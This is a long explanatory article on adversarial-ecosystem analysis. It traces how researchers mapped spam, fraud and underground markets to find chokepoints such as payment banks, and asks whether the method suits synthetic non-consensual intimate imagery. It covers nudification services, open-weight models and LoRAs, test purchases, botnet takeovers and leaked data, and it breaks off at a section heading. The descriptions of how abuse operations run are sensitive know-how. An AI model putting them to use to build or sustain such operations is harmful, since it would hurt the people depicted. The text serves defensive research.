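# Studying how online abusers operate in order to choose defences: lessons from spam, fraud and underground markets for generative-image abuse

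## What the method is and where it came from

Adversarial-ecosystem analysis is the study of the people, suppliers and money behind a form of online abuse in order to choose where to intervene. Computer scientists in San Diego and Berkeley developed it between about 2006 and 2012 while studying email spam. Researchers have since applied it to account fraud and to the underground markets where criminals buy stolen passwords and infected computers. More recently, some have used it to study synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (SNCII), meaning computer-made sexual or nude images of real people who did not consent.

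The method is to find the resource whose loss would hurt the abuser most for the effort the defender has to spend. A resource is anything the operation needs to keep running, such as a web host, a bank account or a place to advertise. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) compares the defender's overhead with the operator's loss. That loss is the replacement cost, meaning the money and time needed to obtain an equivalent resource, plus the revenue forgone in the meantime. If a replacement costs *R* and takes *t* days to arrange, and the operation normally earns *v* a day through that resource, the loss is roughly *R* + *vt*. Levchenko and colleagues could not put exact figures on these quantities for spam, but they thought the differences between resources were large enough to rank them anyway. A chokepoint is a resource that many operators depend on, that few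 suppliers offer and that is slow or costly to replace.

Most defensive work instead targets one item at a time. A filter stops a message, a blacklist blocks an address or a hosting company takes down a page, and the operator obtains another. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and one of the method's originators, told Bigelow (2011), in *Xconomist of the Week*, that attackers had mostly "priced in" these defences. Infected computers in the United States sold in bulk for $100 per thousand, so cleaning one cost the spammer about ten cents. Savage saw no prospect of filters, blacklists and takedowns draining enough money from spam to undermine it, whereas spammers could not cheaply replace their access to card payments.

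Filtering still protects the person whose inbox it covers, and removing an image can spare the person depicted some further exposure. The problem is expecting these measures to shrink the supply. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe the same pattern in SNCII, where one image, model or app disappears and another soon replaces it. The main US federal law on such images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, prohibits distributing them and requires platforms to remove reported ones within 48 hours, but it does not cover the tools that make them. Ding and colleagues also read 63 state laws and found only five that explicitly target technology companies or developers. The great majority target individuals who create, solicit or share the images.

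### Spam, chat rooms and the drug war

Savage described the method's origin in *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011), published in ;login:, the magazine of the computing researchers' association USENIX. He, Vern Paxson of Berkeley and Geoff Voelker of San Diego had spent years working on worms, viruses and attacks that flood a website with traffic. They had solved many technical problems, but the internet was no safer. Around 2006 they came across the trade in stolen accounts, credit cards, mailing lists and spam software, and began to take the profit motive seriously.

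At the time, Savage was reading a history of the drug war that attributed the failure of supply reduction to a poor understanding of the economics of drug distribution. Savage and the others saw the same problem in their own field. They did not know the attackers' value chain, the sequence of resources and services an operator needs to turn abuse into income or another benefit, so they had not noticed that their technical interventions played a minor part at best.

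In *This Is Your Data on Drugs*, Molnar, Egelman and Christin (2010) also drew a warning from drug research. Drug agencies treat a jump in street prices after a seizure as a sign that supply has fallen. Suppose a security team applies the same test to stolen bank accounts, and one bank introduces a perfect defence against phishing, the use of fake messages to trick customers out of their passwords. The thieves switch to imitating a different bank, and the price of a stolen account may never move. The team would conclude from the price that the defence had failed, although it fully protected the bank that used it. Looking only at that bank would lead to the opposite mistake, because the team would miss displacement, the movement of abuse to another place, supplier or technique.

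The group first tried this kind of research in the summer of 2006, when Jason Franklin, an intern from Carnegie Mellon University, analysed a large log of the chat channels where criminals traded. Savage later called the resulting 2007 paper "shallow" and wrong in quite a few places, but also the group's turning point. As Molnar and colleagues pointed out, the log recorded asking prices but not how many sales went through or for how much, because sellers advertised in public and then haggled in private.

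Better evidence came from spam itself, partly by accident. Voelker had access to an old internet domain with no real users, so nearly everything sent to it was spam. Two master's students followed the links in these messages and grouped the web pages that looked alike, which showed that researchers could study the shops separately from the advertisements. The students' software also visited too many pages belonging to the operators of Storm, a large network of infected computers, and Storm automatically responded with a flood of traffic. Other students grew curious and ran captive copies of the Storm program. Over several months of guesswork, they decoded its operators' commands.

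From then on the researchers could watch spam from the sender's side. That access let Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measure, in *Spamalytics* (2008), how often spam leads to a sale. The access also contributed to *Click Trajectories*, which traced nearly all the spam-advertised goods it studied to a handful of banks. In 2012 the US National Science Foundation gave the San Diego and Berkeley teams, with a colleague at George Mason University, $10 million over five years to extend the work. When UC San Diego announced the award in *$10 Million NSF Grant to Help Computer Scientists Understand the World*, banks, brand owners and government agencies were still testing whether pressure on payments would work in practice.

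The approach remained uncommon. Savage told Bigelow this was because it takes a lot of time and does not lend itself to selling a product. *Click Trajectories* had fifteen authors, who at one point had worked for 18 months with nothing to show for it.

### How the spam business fitted together

A botnet is a network of infected computers that one operator controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. In the Storm botnet, ordinary infected machines sent the spam, a second set relayed messages, and a few master servers in data centres issued the commands. Some botnet operators sent spam for themselves, but by 2010 many rented their networks to spammers under contract.

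Spammers seldom sold goods themselves. An affiliate programme ran the shop, the payments and the delivery, and paid its affiliates, independent advertisers such as spammers, a commission on each sale, typically 30 to 50 per cent according to Levchenko and colleagues. Thomas, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, explain why this suited both parties. Affiliates had no money tied up in stock and could move to another programme if one collapsed. The programme paid only for results, so it could sign up hundreds or thousands of affiliates and lose little on the many who never sold anything. Defenders can therefore do the programme more damage by cutting off something it supplies to every affiliate, such as its payment service, than by removing a single spammer.

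Thomas and colleagues argue more generally that criminals who buy from specialists work more cheaply than those who do everything themselves, but come to depend on suppliers whom a defender may be able to reach. They compare a policy of only protecting users and systems to fighting fires. However, they leave open how widely criminals have adopted this division of labour, and they note that researchers mostly see the criminals who trade in the open.

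Card payments need a little more explanation, since much of the later argument rests on them. Besides the customer and the merchant, four parties take part:

- The issuing bank is the customer's bank, which supplied the card.
- The acquiring bank holds the merchant's account and receives card payments on the merchant's behalf.
- The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the two banks and sets the rules for both.
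- The payment processor handles the technical side, passing transactions between the merchant and the payment system.

When a customer enters a card number, the processor submits the payment request. If the issuing bank approves it, the money travels through the card network to the acquiring bank, which is the merchant's bank, and then to the merchant. A defender may have no power over an anonymous shop in another country, but the network has a contract with the shop's bank and can fine or expel that bank. Even sellers of counterfeit pills had an incentive to deliver their goods. Levchenko and colleagues observe that a shop that took the money and shipped nothing would provoke chargebacks, in which customers reclaim their payments through the card system, and would put its standing with its payment providers at risk.

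### Three ways of making SNCII

SNCII at first targeted largely celebrities. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) warns that anyone whose photographs others can obtain is now a potential target. Most victims are women and girls, and since 2023 nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported pupils using AI tools to make sexual images of classmates, according to figures cited by Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) in *It Takes a Forum*. People who make such images have three main routes, which differ in who supplies the capability and who, if anyone, gets paid.

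A nudification service is a website, app or chat bot that makes SNCII from an uploaded photograph, usually for payment. The customer buys credits and gets an image within minutes, without needing any technical skill. Like a shop advertised through spam, the service needs hosting, customers, advertising and a way to take money. Several services reward users who bring in new customers, much as affiliate programmes rewarded spammers.

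Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, publish the parameters, the numbers that a model acquires in training, so anyone can download them and run or alter the model on their own computer. Because no company sees the user's requests, none can refuse them. Users often combine such a model with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that adapts it to a particular person, style or subject. They share models and LoRAs on websites called model hubs and learn from other people on forums how to use them, often for free.

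The remaining route is through general-purpose chatbots that can also produce or edit pictures. In late December 2025, users of the social network X got Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to generate thousands of sexualised images of women and girls, many of them in public replies. Defenders already know which company runs the model, and that company can change what the model will produce. The difficulty is getting the company to do so, and users may then find another chatbot.

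### The claim that the method transfers

Medeiros and colleagues, who studied posts on the forums 4chan and Reddit, argue that knowledge of how adversaries operate can provide a basis for targeted defences against SNCII, as it has against other abuse. They cite four earlier studies as precedent: Franklin's chat-room paper, *Spamalytics*, a 2019 investigation of people who hijack accounts for hire, and a 2009 analysis of a botnet that researchers had taken over.

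Franklin's paper and *Spamalytics* described criminal businesses, but neither tested a defence. They are good evidence that outsiders can learn how an abusive trade works, but weak evidence that this knowledge will identify a defence that reduces the abuse. Judging whether it will requires looking at what happened when somebody acted on the findings. Medeiros and colleagues themselves say that the earlier literature does not capture the distinct dynamics of SNCII.

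The most obvious difference is the motive. Molnar and colleagues expected criminals who work for money to be fairly predictable, because they drop unprofitable schemes. Thomas and colleagues likewise built their account around money from victims, which the specialist suppliers need to stay in business. A nudification service fits that description well enough, but someone who uses a free model at home to make images of a classmate has no revenue to lose. The *vt* in the operator's loss is then zero, and *R* may be no more than the trouble of finding another copy of a file.

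Success is harder to define, too. Spam does its damage largely by volume, and a defender who halved it could fairly claim a good result. A single SNCII image can do lasting harm to the person in it, and a fall in the total is no comfort to her if hers is still circulating. Whether the method transfers therefore has to be settled for each of the three routes separately, by taking it through the same steps that the spam researchers followed:

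1. Map the operation: who does what, which resources each role needs, and where the money or other payoff comes from.
2. Gather evidence on operators who hide. Sources include forum posts, leaked records, captive copies of criminal software and test purchases, which are orders that investigators place to learn who handles the payment and who supplies the goods or service. Law and research ethics limit all of them.
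3. Estimate what the operation earns and what it spends, so that a loss which looks dramatic from outside can be compared with its actual margins.
4. Find the resource that is hardest to replace, weighing the operator's loss against the defender's overhead.
5. Act on that resource, usually through a company or authority that controls it, such as a bank or a model hub.
6. Check whether the abuse fell or merely moved, and keep checking for long enough to catch the operators who needed a few months to find a substitute.

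## Mapping the roles, resources and dependencies

The simplest way to start a map is to follow one sale from advertisement to delivery and list every supplier involved. Levchenko and colleagues divided this route for spam into three stages. Advertising covers everything that gets a potential customer to click on a link. Click support covers everything that has to work after the click: a domain name, a name server that translates it into a numerical address, a machine that hosts the pages, and the shop itself. In realization, the seller collects the payment and sends the goods.

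### One order, from the Grum botnet to Chennai

On 27 October 2010 a botnet called Grum delivered an email titled "VIAGRA Official Site", which contained a picture of tablets with their prices. Clicking the picture took the browser to a domain registered nine days earlier through reg.ru, a Russian registrar (a company that sells domain names). A name server in China gave the address of a machine in Brazil, and that machine displayed a shop called Pharmacy Express. The shop was a brand of Mailien, an affiliate programme based in Russia.

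At checkout, the shop redirected the customer to a separate payment site on a server in Turkey, which took the card details and issued an order number. The customer then received a confirmation email with a tracking number and a contact address for questions. The customer's bank sent the money to the acquiring bank, Azerigazbank in Baku. Ten days later the tablets arrived in an envelope with postal markings that identified the sender as PPW, a supplier in Chennai, India.

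The customers were the researchers. This one order involved machines or companies in six foreign countries, and no single authority had power over all of them. Shutting down the machine in Brazil would have interrupted the sale, but Mailien would have kept its bank, its supplier and its other websites.

One order cannot show what is typical, so Levchenko and colleagues repeated the exercise on three months of spam containing nearly a billion links. About 365 million of these links advertised drugs, replica goods or software. They led to 69,002 domains, whose pages fell into only 1,039 groups of near-identical designs. The researchers traced these groups to 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands. Fifteen of the brands used the same order-number formats and email templates and belonged to one programme, ZedCash, so there were fewer than 45 independent businesses.

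Nearly a third of the links the researchers visited redirected the browser at least once, often from a throwaway domain to a more lasting one. They mapped the final domain because the operator had more reason to protect it.

### Profit centres and support centres

Many people in the criminal economy never deal with the public. Thomas and colleagues therefore sort its activities by where the money comes from. A profit centre brings in money from outside that economy, by selling counterfeit goods or emptying bank accounts. A support centre sells goods and services to other criminals, such as infected computers, fake accounts or the labour of people who solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs.

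The main example is a spammer who advertises replica handbags on Twitter. The spammer needs many fake accounts and buys them from a specialist. That specialist pays for internet addresses that Twitter has not yet blocked, workers to solve CAPTCHAs, and foreign SIM cards to pass text-message checks. Once a Twitter user clicks a link, other suppliers provide the domain and hosting, and an affiliate programme handles the sale, as it does for email spam. All the money in this chain ultimately comes from the person who bought the handbag.

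The distinction matters for choosing an intervention. Pressure on a support centre raises prices for every scheme that buys from it. When Google began to require phone verification, the price of a thousand fake Google accounts rose from roughly $30 to $500. A scheme with high enough margins can pay the new price and carry on. Closing a profit centre removes the income, but its suppliers can work for someone else. Sales of fake anti-virus software stopped abruptly in 2011, after police, banks and researchers froze the payments and dismantled a botnet that distributed it. By 2012 and 2013 its main successor was ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One of the best-known versions took Bitcoin and prepaid vouchers, so a block on card payments would not have stopped it.

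Two parts of this framework fit image abuse badly. First, Thomas and colleagues assume that support centres have no credible lawful use and would disappear without criminal customers. Cloud hosts, model hubs and open-weight image models have many lawful users, so they would survive without nudification, and removing them entirely would harm those users. Second, the framework treats the person who pays as the victim, or at least as someone who may complain. Thomas and colleagues note that schemes close to outright theft are the most likely to provoke disputed card charges. A customer who pays for a nudified image and receives it has no such reason to dispute the charge, and the woman in the photograph is not a party to the payment.

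### Eleven technologies in five roles

For SNCII, the broadest map so far is the one by Ding and colleagues. They drew on more than a hundred sources, including academic studies, news investigations, laws, platform rules and code repositories, and grouped the technologies they found by what each contributes:

- Creation: training datasets, generative models, and the interfaces through which people use them.
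- Distribution: the channels where images circulate, such as social networks and dedicated websites.
- Proliferation and discovery: creator communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.
- Infrastructure: developer platforms, which include model hubs, and critical service providers such as cloud hosts, domain services and log-in services.
- Monetization: payment processors, including card companies and cryptocurrencies.

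They looked for further sources whenever they found a gap, and included a technology only if several concrete sources documented its part in the abuse. This rule biases the map towards what journalists and researchers have already noticed. They kept the categories general so that the map would outlast any particular app or model.

The choice of categories affects which dependencies a map shows. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) presents an earlier, smaller map that follows the image from creation through distribution to consumption and includes the photograph that the user uploads. Every nudification service needs such a photograph, but the later map has no category for it because a photograph is not a technology.

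### Matching the spam chain to image abuse

The paid services resemble the spam shops most closely. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 nudification websites, from the home page to account deletion, and found ordinary commercial storefronts that took cards and cryptocurrency. An article published by USENIX reports that most such platforms pay referral commissions of up to 50 per cent, about as much as in spam. Five of the 20 sites sold their highest-paying customers access to an API, which lets other programs use the service directly. These five are, in Thomas and colleagues' terms, profit centres when they sell images to the public and support centres when they sell capacity to other operators.

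The table matches each link of the spam chain with its counterpart in paid nudification and in the free use of open-weight models. The last two rows cover links found in image abuse but not in spam.

| Spam chain | Paid nudification service | Open-weight models from hubs and forums |
|---|---|---|
| Botnets and spam email | Social media adverts, referral links, search engines, app stores | Forum threads and search engines; no paid advertising |
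| Domain name and name servers | The same | None of the user's own |
| Web hosting | Cloud hosting and content delivery | Model hubs and file-sharing services |
| Shop run by an affiliate programme | Website, app or chat bot, often with a referral scheme | None |
| Shop templates and advertising material for affiliates | API access for people who build further sites | Written guides and experienced users who answer questions |
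| Acquiring bank and card network | Cards, cryptocurrency, app-store purchases | None, unless the user pays for custom work |
| Supplier who ships the goods | An image model, run by the service or by another company | The user's own computer |
| None | Photograph of a real person | Photograph of a real person |
| None | Circulation of the finished image | Circulation of the finished image |

The right-hand column has no entry for the shop and usually none for the payment, although some peripheral trade exists. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, a study of a large freelance marketplace, identified 593 offers of AI-made sexual content and found that some sellers would train a sexually explicit LoRA to order. With a general-purpose chatbot, by contrast, a single company may supply nearly every link.

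A map copied from spam would omit two links, the source photograph and the circulation of the finished image. Ding and colleagues report that schools in Australia and South Korea have tried to protect photographs by letting pupils remove their pictures from the yearbook. This puts the burden on the people at risk and does nothing about photographs that are already online. The spam chain ends when the parcel arrives, but much of the harm from an intimate image begins after delivery. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, found that public humiliation was a common motive and that some users posted images openly to do as much damage as possible. What these users gain comes from an audience, so a map of payments would not show it.

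### Technologies, actors or resources

Ding and colleagues organise their map by technology, which makes it easy to see which kind of product a law or company policy covers. But the map leaves out people and ownership. Medeiros and colleagues object that such a map does not show who moves the components from one user to another. Google appears in the evidence for at least five of the eleven categories, through its image models, search engine, app store, log-in service and payment service. There may therefore be far fewer companies to persuade than there are categories.

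Medeiros and colleagues mapped actors and resources instead. Their actor labels describe what someone is doing in a post, such as advertising a service or teaching a newcomer. More than 95 per cent of the 4chan posts they collected were anonymous, so the labels apply to posts rather than people. The 3,659 teaching posts they counted could have come from a few dozen people or a few thousand. A map of forum users also misses any supplier that never posts there, such as a cloud host or a bank.

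Resources can be divided into primary ones, which people use directly to make images, and secondary ones, which people use to share the primary ones. For example, a LoRA is a primary resource, and the file-sharing service that carries it is secondary. The resource is the best unit for analysing an adversarial ecosystem, because each resource can be assessed by how hard it is to replace. But this approach treats the supply of people as fixed. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that active providers on 4chan also stimulate demand and train new providers, so removing a file leaves someone who can make another and teach others to do the same.

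A defender needs all three kinds of information and can record them in a table with one row per resource, showing who uses it, which technology delivers it and which company could withdraw it.

### How a map misleads

Even a complete map doesn't show which target to choose. In the diagram by Ding and colleagues, a search engine and a payment processor each have one box, and the diagram doesn't show which would be harder for an operator to replace.

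Thomas and colleagues loosely measured dependency by comparing the number of outside things a service requires with the number of criminal uses it has. By this measure, CAPTCHA solving is close to the foundation of the underground economy, since many schemes use it and it requires nothing from other criminals. Yet researchers had found at least eight competing services, some charging as little as $1 per thousand puzzles, so buyers could easily switch from one to another.

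A component may also appear on the map even though hardly anyone trades in it. In *Plug and Prey?*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) checked the inventory of Thomas and colleagues against eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017. They classified about 44,000 listings and found offers for most of the components, but the choice was often narrow and sales were modest. Services for turning stolen assets into cash had the most listings and the highest revenue. They conservatively estimated that sales between criminal businesses totalled a little over $8 million for the whole period. Anonymous markets suit one-off purchases, and van Wegberg and colleagues accept that affiliate programmes and subscriptions are probably sold elsewhere, so few listings or sales in their data are only weak evidence that a service was rare.

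Tracing one transaction from end to end will usually expose missing links in a map. In the Pharmacy Express case, the transaction could be traced all the way to the delivered envelope. In nudification, the trail tends to stop at the website. Ding and colleagues know of no study that establishes which models the commercial services use, and Gibson and colleagues, for ethical reasons, did not upload photographs to find out what the sites delivered. Some suppliers become known only when they withdraw. In May 2025, the largest website for sexual deepfakes closed after what its operators called a "critical service provider" permanently ended its service. Outsiders do not know which company that was.

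Volumes also need checking, because a raw count can be worse than none. Of the 17.8 million domains in the spam that Levchenko and colleagues collected, about 13.6 million came from one botnet, Rustock, whose operators had filled their messages with junk addresses to spoil the blacklists. Grum, which advertised Pharmacy Express, sent nearly 12 million links that pointed to just 348 domains. A map that weighted botnets by the number of domains would have made Rustock look tens of thousands of times more important than Grum. Counts of forum posts can mislead in a similar way. Medeiros and colleagues found 13,834 posts that mentioned LoRAs and only 811 that mentioned written guides hosted on one text-hosting site, but people may mention LoRAs more often because they are plentiful, and one guide can serve thousands of readers.

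Finally, a useful map records what the operator would do after losing each part. One registrar handled almost 40 per cent of the spam-advertised domains, but targeting it might achieve little because a new domain could cost less than a dollar. Little of this information exists yet for SNCII, and Ding and colleagues leave to future research how the loss of one technology would affect the others.

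## Gathering evidence on operators who hide, within law and ethics

Operators hide their suppliers and costs, which are what a defender most needs to know. Some of this information comes out anyway, because criminals who want customers have to advertise. Researchers can learn more by placing orders, gaining control of the operator's machines or using leaked records. These methods bring them closer to the abuse they are studying, and several become unlawful or indefensible when the product is a sexual image of a real person.

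### Reading the public markets

Researchers can read what criminals post in public with few resources and no dealings with them. For *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants* (2007), Franklin, Paxson and colleagues logged the chat channels where criminals traded stolen cards, bank logins and hacked computers. Between January and August 2006, they saved more than 13 million public messages from about 113,000 nicknames. A commentary, *Thoughts on "Internet Miscreants"*, praises the data but points out that the researchers never explained how they chose the channels, so readers cannot tell how typical these were.

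Franklin and colleagues labelled 3,789 randomly chosen lines by hand and trained software on them to sort the rest. When the software flagged a message as an advert for hacked computers, it was right 68 per cent of the time, and it missed more than half of such adverts. The researchers adjusted their totals for these errors. Sellers also ran scripts that repeated the same advert at regular intervals, so an average day had about 45,000 repeated messages and 19,000 new ones.

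The researchers estimated the market's value to show that it mattered. They found 87,143 distinct card numbers that satisfied the checksum, an arithmetic test that every genuine card number passes. They multiplied this count by $427.50, the median loss in complaints about card fraud, and got just over $37 million. Adding the balances of the bank accounts that traders had posted brought the total to more than $93 million.

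This sum assumes that every card was active, every account was real and thieves emptied all of them. It also includes nearly $16 million in mortgage balances, which are normally debts that a thief can't withdraw. Franklin and colleagues accepted that they had probably overvalued the data posted in the channels, but noted that sellers might be holding back many more cards. They looked up a sample of 181 card numbers in a commercial database of stolen ones and found about half of them.

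The log is better evidence of how the traders dealt with one another. They constantly feared "rippers", people who took payment and delivered nothing. Channel administrators therefore gave a mark of approval to sellers who had posted samples of usable data. The administrators also ran a command that supposedly looked up a card's credit limit. Franklin and colleagues read the source code of one such program and found that it generated its reply from the card number without checking anything. Traders used the command 129,464 times and entered 25,696 different card numbers, which the administrators could have kept.

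Police could arrest traders or shut down the servers, but that often required several countries to cooperate, and the markets tended to reappear elsewhere. Franklin and colleagues proposed increasing the distrust that already existed in the markets. Defenders could register many false sellers, win approval for them, take buyers' money and deliver nothing, until buyers could no longer rely on approval. They could also make false accusations against reliable sellers. The researchers tried neither idea. The easiest way they proposed to win approval was to copy stolen card numbers from one channel into another, which would have exposed the cardholders a second time.

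### Advertisements and actual sales

The best-known objection to this kind of research came from two Microsoft researchers, Herley and Florêncio. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, they reviewed five accounts of the underground economy, including Franklin's, and found no confirmed sale of illicit goods in any of them. All five relied on counts of adverts. The security company Symantec, for example, had observed stolen card numbers with a total asking price of $163 million and estimated their potential worth at $5.3 billion by assuming a typical fraud loss of $350 per card. Herley and Florêncio instead assumed that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers doubled their money. They got $82 million, which they still thought was high.

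They also doubted that such a market could work. They relied on economist George Akerlof's model of a "market for lemons", in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose that quality *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A seller will accept any price above *q*, and a buyer who could see the quality would pay up to 1.5*q*. At a price *p*, only goods with a quality below *p* are for sale, so their average quality is *p*/2 and a buyer will offer no more than 0.75*p*. That is less than *p* at any price, so nobody trades, even though a buyer who knew an item's quality would have paid enough for it.

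Stolen data fits this model well. A buyer cannot check a card's credit limit without alerting its owner or the bank, and cannot tell how many other people have bought the same number. Buyers could not get refunds, and a seller with a bad reputation could return under another nickname.

Herley and Florêncio describe the losses to cheats as a tax on every deal and give an example of how high it might be. In it, a stolen card would yield $350 in fraud, but banks block 90 per cent of attempts, so it is worth $35 on average. Cards sell for $3.50, and buyers want to double their money. If a share *r* of the cards comes from cheats, then 35(1 − *r*) = 7, so *r* is 0.8 and four in five cards on offer would be worthless. The figures are illustrative, and Herley and Florêncio say that nobody could measure the real rate without seeing deals close.

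They conclude that serious criminals avoid the tax by working with partners they already know, which leaves the open channels to newcomers, people who cannot turn stolen goods into money, and cheats. If so, the defence Franklin and colleagues proposed would add little, since the traders were already cheating one another on a large scale.

Levchenko and colleagues replied briefly in their spam study that the lemon-market idea was untested and made no difference to their own question of how the parts of the business fitted together. A researcher can find out which bank serves a spam shop without believing what the shop's owner says about profits. This is a good answer where the researcher can check each connection independently. It is weaker for a map drawn from forum posts, because people who advertise openly may use different suppliers from gangs that don't need to advertise.

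Later work also suggests that some criminal markets learned to control cheating. Allodi, Corradin and Massacci, in *Then and Now*, argue that these markets came to resemble legitimate trading forums such as eBay in their rules and design. Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues (2011), in *An analysis of underground forums*, used leaked databases from six forums to study how members who had good reason to distrust each other gained and lost trust.

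Adverts are somewhat useful even without reliable sums. Herley and Florêncio reason that anyone who sells in such a costly market has no better outlet, so the goods on offer must be easy to acquire and hard to turn into money. A glut of cheap stolen cards therefore suggests that cashing them is the hard part, and that the cards themselves are a poor chokepoint for defenders to target.

### Posing as a customer

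Researchers can find out whether a seller delivers by placing an order. *Re: CAPTCHAs*, published by Marti Motoyama and colleagues in 2010, reports a test of eight services that solve CAPTCHAs for paying customers. The researchers sent the services puzzles over several months and recorded the price, speed and accuracy of the answers. Prices ran from about $1 to $20 per thousand. The services got most of the puzzles right, usually in well under half a minute. Low-paid people did most of the work, so making the puzzles harder for software would not have stopped the services.

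The study lets a defender compare the price of solving a CAPTCHA with what an attacker earns by solving it. At $1 per thousand, each puzzle costs the attacker a tenth of a cent. That is enough to deter someone who earns less than that per attempt, such as by posting junk comments on obscure websites, but not someone who can sell the resulting email account for several cents. A website can therefore treat the CAPTCHA as a small charge on attackers and add other checks wherever an account is worth more than that.

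In *Hack for Hire* (2019), Ariana Mirian and colleagues at UC San Diego and Google applied the same approach to people who offer to break into email accounts. They contacted 27 services that advertised in English, Russian or Chinese, mostly at prices between $100 and $500. The targets were invented people with realistic Gmail accounts and an online presence, so no real person lost any privacy. Ten services never replied, twelve replied but never attacked, and only five launched an attack.

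Those five mostly sent phishing messages tailored to the target. Their fake login pages could also collect the code that Google sends by text message as a second check, so these codes did not reliably protect the account. A physical security key would have protected it, because the key responds only to the genuine website and gives the victim no code to type into a fake one. Mirian and colleagues therefore recommended these keys for people at risk of targeted attacks. They also concluded that the trade was small and badly run, which was a reason not to redesign every user's login around it.

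A researcher who had only read the adverts would have counted 27 suppliers. Trying to buy from them reduced the count to five, much as Herley and Florêncio would have predicted. But when Levchenko and colleagues attempted 120 purchases from spam shops, only 56 payments went through, and 49 of those orders arrived. Four of the other seven were apparently sent, or sent again, after the researchers had given up their mailbox. In the remaining three cases, the shop may have kept the money without sending anything.

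Payment probably explains much of the difference. The chat-room traders used systems such as e-gold, which promised anonymous and irreversible transfers. Customers who paid by card could demand a refund through their bank if they were cheated. How well adverts indicate supply therefore depends on what happens to a seller who fails to deliver.

### Taking over the operator's machines

Buying shows the customer's side of an operation, but Brett Stone-Gross and colleagues at UC Santa Barbara saw the operator's side when they took over Torpig, a botnet that stole bank logins and card numbers. *Your Botnet Is My Botnet* (2009) describes the takeover. The infected computers regularly calculated new web addresses for contacting their controllers, so that blocking one address would achieve little. The researchers worked out the calculation and registered some of the upcoming addresses before the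 operators did. For ten days in early 2009, the infected computers reported to the researchers instead.

They counted more than 180,000 infected computers and received almost 70 gigabytes of stolen data. Torpig gave each infected machine an identifier, so they could count machines separately from internet addresses. More than 1.2 million addresses contacted them, because many connections change address from day to day. An outsider who counted addresses, the basis of many earlier estimates of botnet size, would have overstated Torpig's size nearly sevenfold.

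Stone-Gross and colleagues had the stolen cards and accounts themselves, but could only value ten days of data at between $83,000 and $8.3 million, because they had to rely on Symantec's range of underground asking prices. Better access to the stolen goods didn't solve the problem that Herley and Florêncio had identified.

Defenders who can predict which internet addresses a malicious program will contact can buy those addresses, or ask the companies that register them to block them. This works only while the list is short. The malicious program Conficker could generate 50,000 candidate addresses a day, and its operators needed to register just one. The operators of Torpig, another malicious program of the period, recovered their network by sending the infected machines an updated program.

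Taking over a botnet makes researchers responsible for computers that belong to crime victims. Stone-Gross and colleagues resolved to minimise harm to victims while running the botnet and to collect enough information to notify those affected. They did not send the computers any new instructions to steal, and they passed data to banks and law enforcement. Even so, they held thousands of strangers' passwords without the owners' consent.

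Infiltration can be less intrusive. *Combating Internet Attacks By Infiltrating Cybercrime* (Paxson, 2014) describes how researchers repeatedly downloaded malware from four affiliate programmes that paid people to install it on other people's computers. In five months they collected more than a million files, about 9,000 of them distinct, and learned what the programmes were distributing without controlling anyone's machine.

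Neither technique has an obvious counterpart in image abuse. Researchers who took over a nudification service would receive the photographs customers upload and the sexual images the service makes from them. Some would probably show children, and the researchers would have no lawful way to keep those images for study.

### Using leaked records

Public chat logs and forum posts usually stop when a deal becomes serious. In one exception, recorded in an early USENIX account of the trading channels, a trader pasted a private conversation into the public channel to expose another as a cheat. Overdorf, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Underground*, observe that private messages are especially informative but seldom reach researchers unless a forum's database leaks. They trained software to predict which public posts would lead to private conversations, so that an analyst who could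 see only the public posts would know where to look.

Leaks have nonetheless been important. *Structural analysis of online criminal social networks* uses anonymised private messages from four former black-market forums to map who dealt with whom. In spam research, leaked accounts from large pharmacy programmes later let researchers replace estimates of sales with actual figures. In *SoK*, Marjanov and Hutchings surveyed 31 studies published since 2010 on markets for stolen data and found that eight had used leaked marketplace databases.

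Researchers need to check such databases before relying on them. Marjanov and Hutchings note that a competing marketplace stole and released some of them, and a competitor might have reasons to alter the data. Researchers can compare a leak with what the forum displayed publicly, but this does not verify the private messages. Leaks also cover only the markets that somebody broke into, which may have been the more careless ones.

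Researchers have a fair argument for using leaked data. The theft has already happened, and criminals and journalists can often read the records whether or not researchers do. Using an existing leak also means researchers don't need to pay criminals or deceive them. But the people whose private messages were leaked never agreed to be studied, and they may include curious visitors and victims as well as offenders. Academics who welcome every leak may also encourage more thefts. Using a leak is easiest to justify when the findings could help protect people, the researchers report on groups instead of individuals, and nobody tries to identify anyone in the data.

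Marjanov and Hutchings found that ten of the 31 studies reported approval from an ethics board, and seven addressed some ethical concerns without mentioning such a review. The other fourteen, including the 2011 study of the six forums, did not mention ethics. The more recent studies address it more often. Practice also varies by country, since many European universities require ethical approval for research on existing data and many American ones do not.

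Police may demand a copy of stored data that contains offenders' personal details, and a university that wants to share the data with researchers abroad must comply with the laws of more than one country. Many researchers therefore delete their data or describe it only vaguely, which prevents others from checking their results. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre offers a workable compromise by collecting data from criminal forums and sharing it with researchers who sign a legal agreement.

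Public and leaked sources can both give an incomplete picture. Marjanov and Hutchings report that markets for stolen data have become shorter-lived, that researchers watch them for shorter periods, and that a typical snapshot covers only a small part of a market's life. Nearly all the studies concern markets in English, with some in Russian and German. A resource that looks indispensable in such a snapshot may have an equivalent on a forum nobody has studied.

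### What made test purchases defensible for spam

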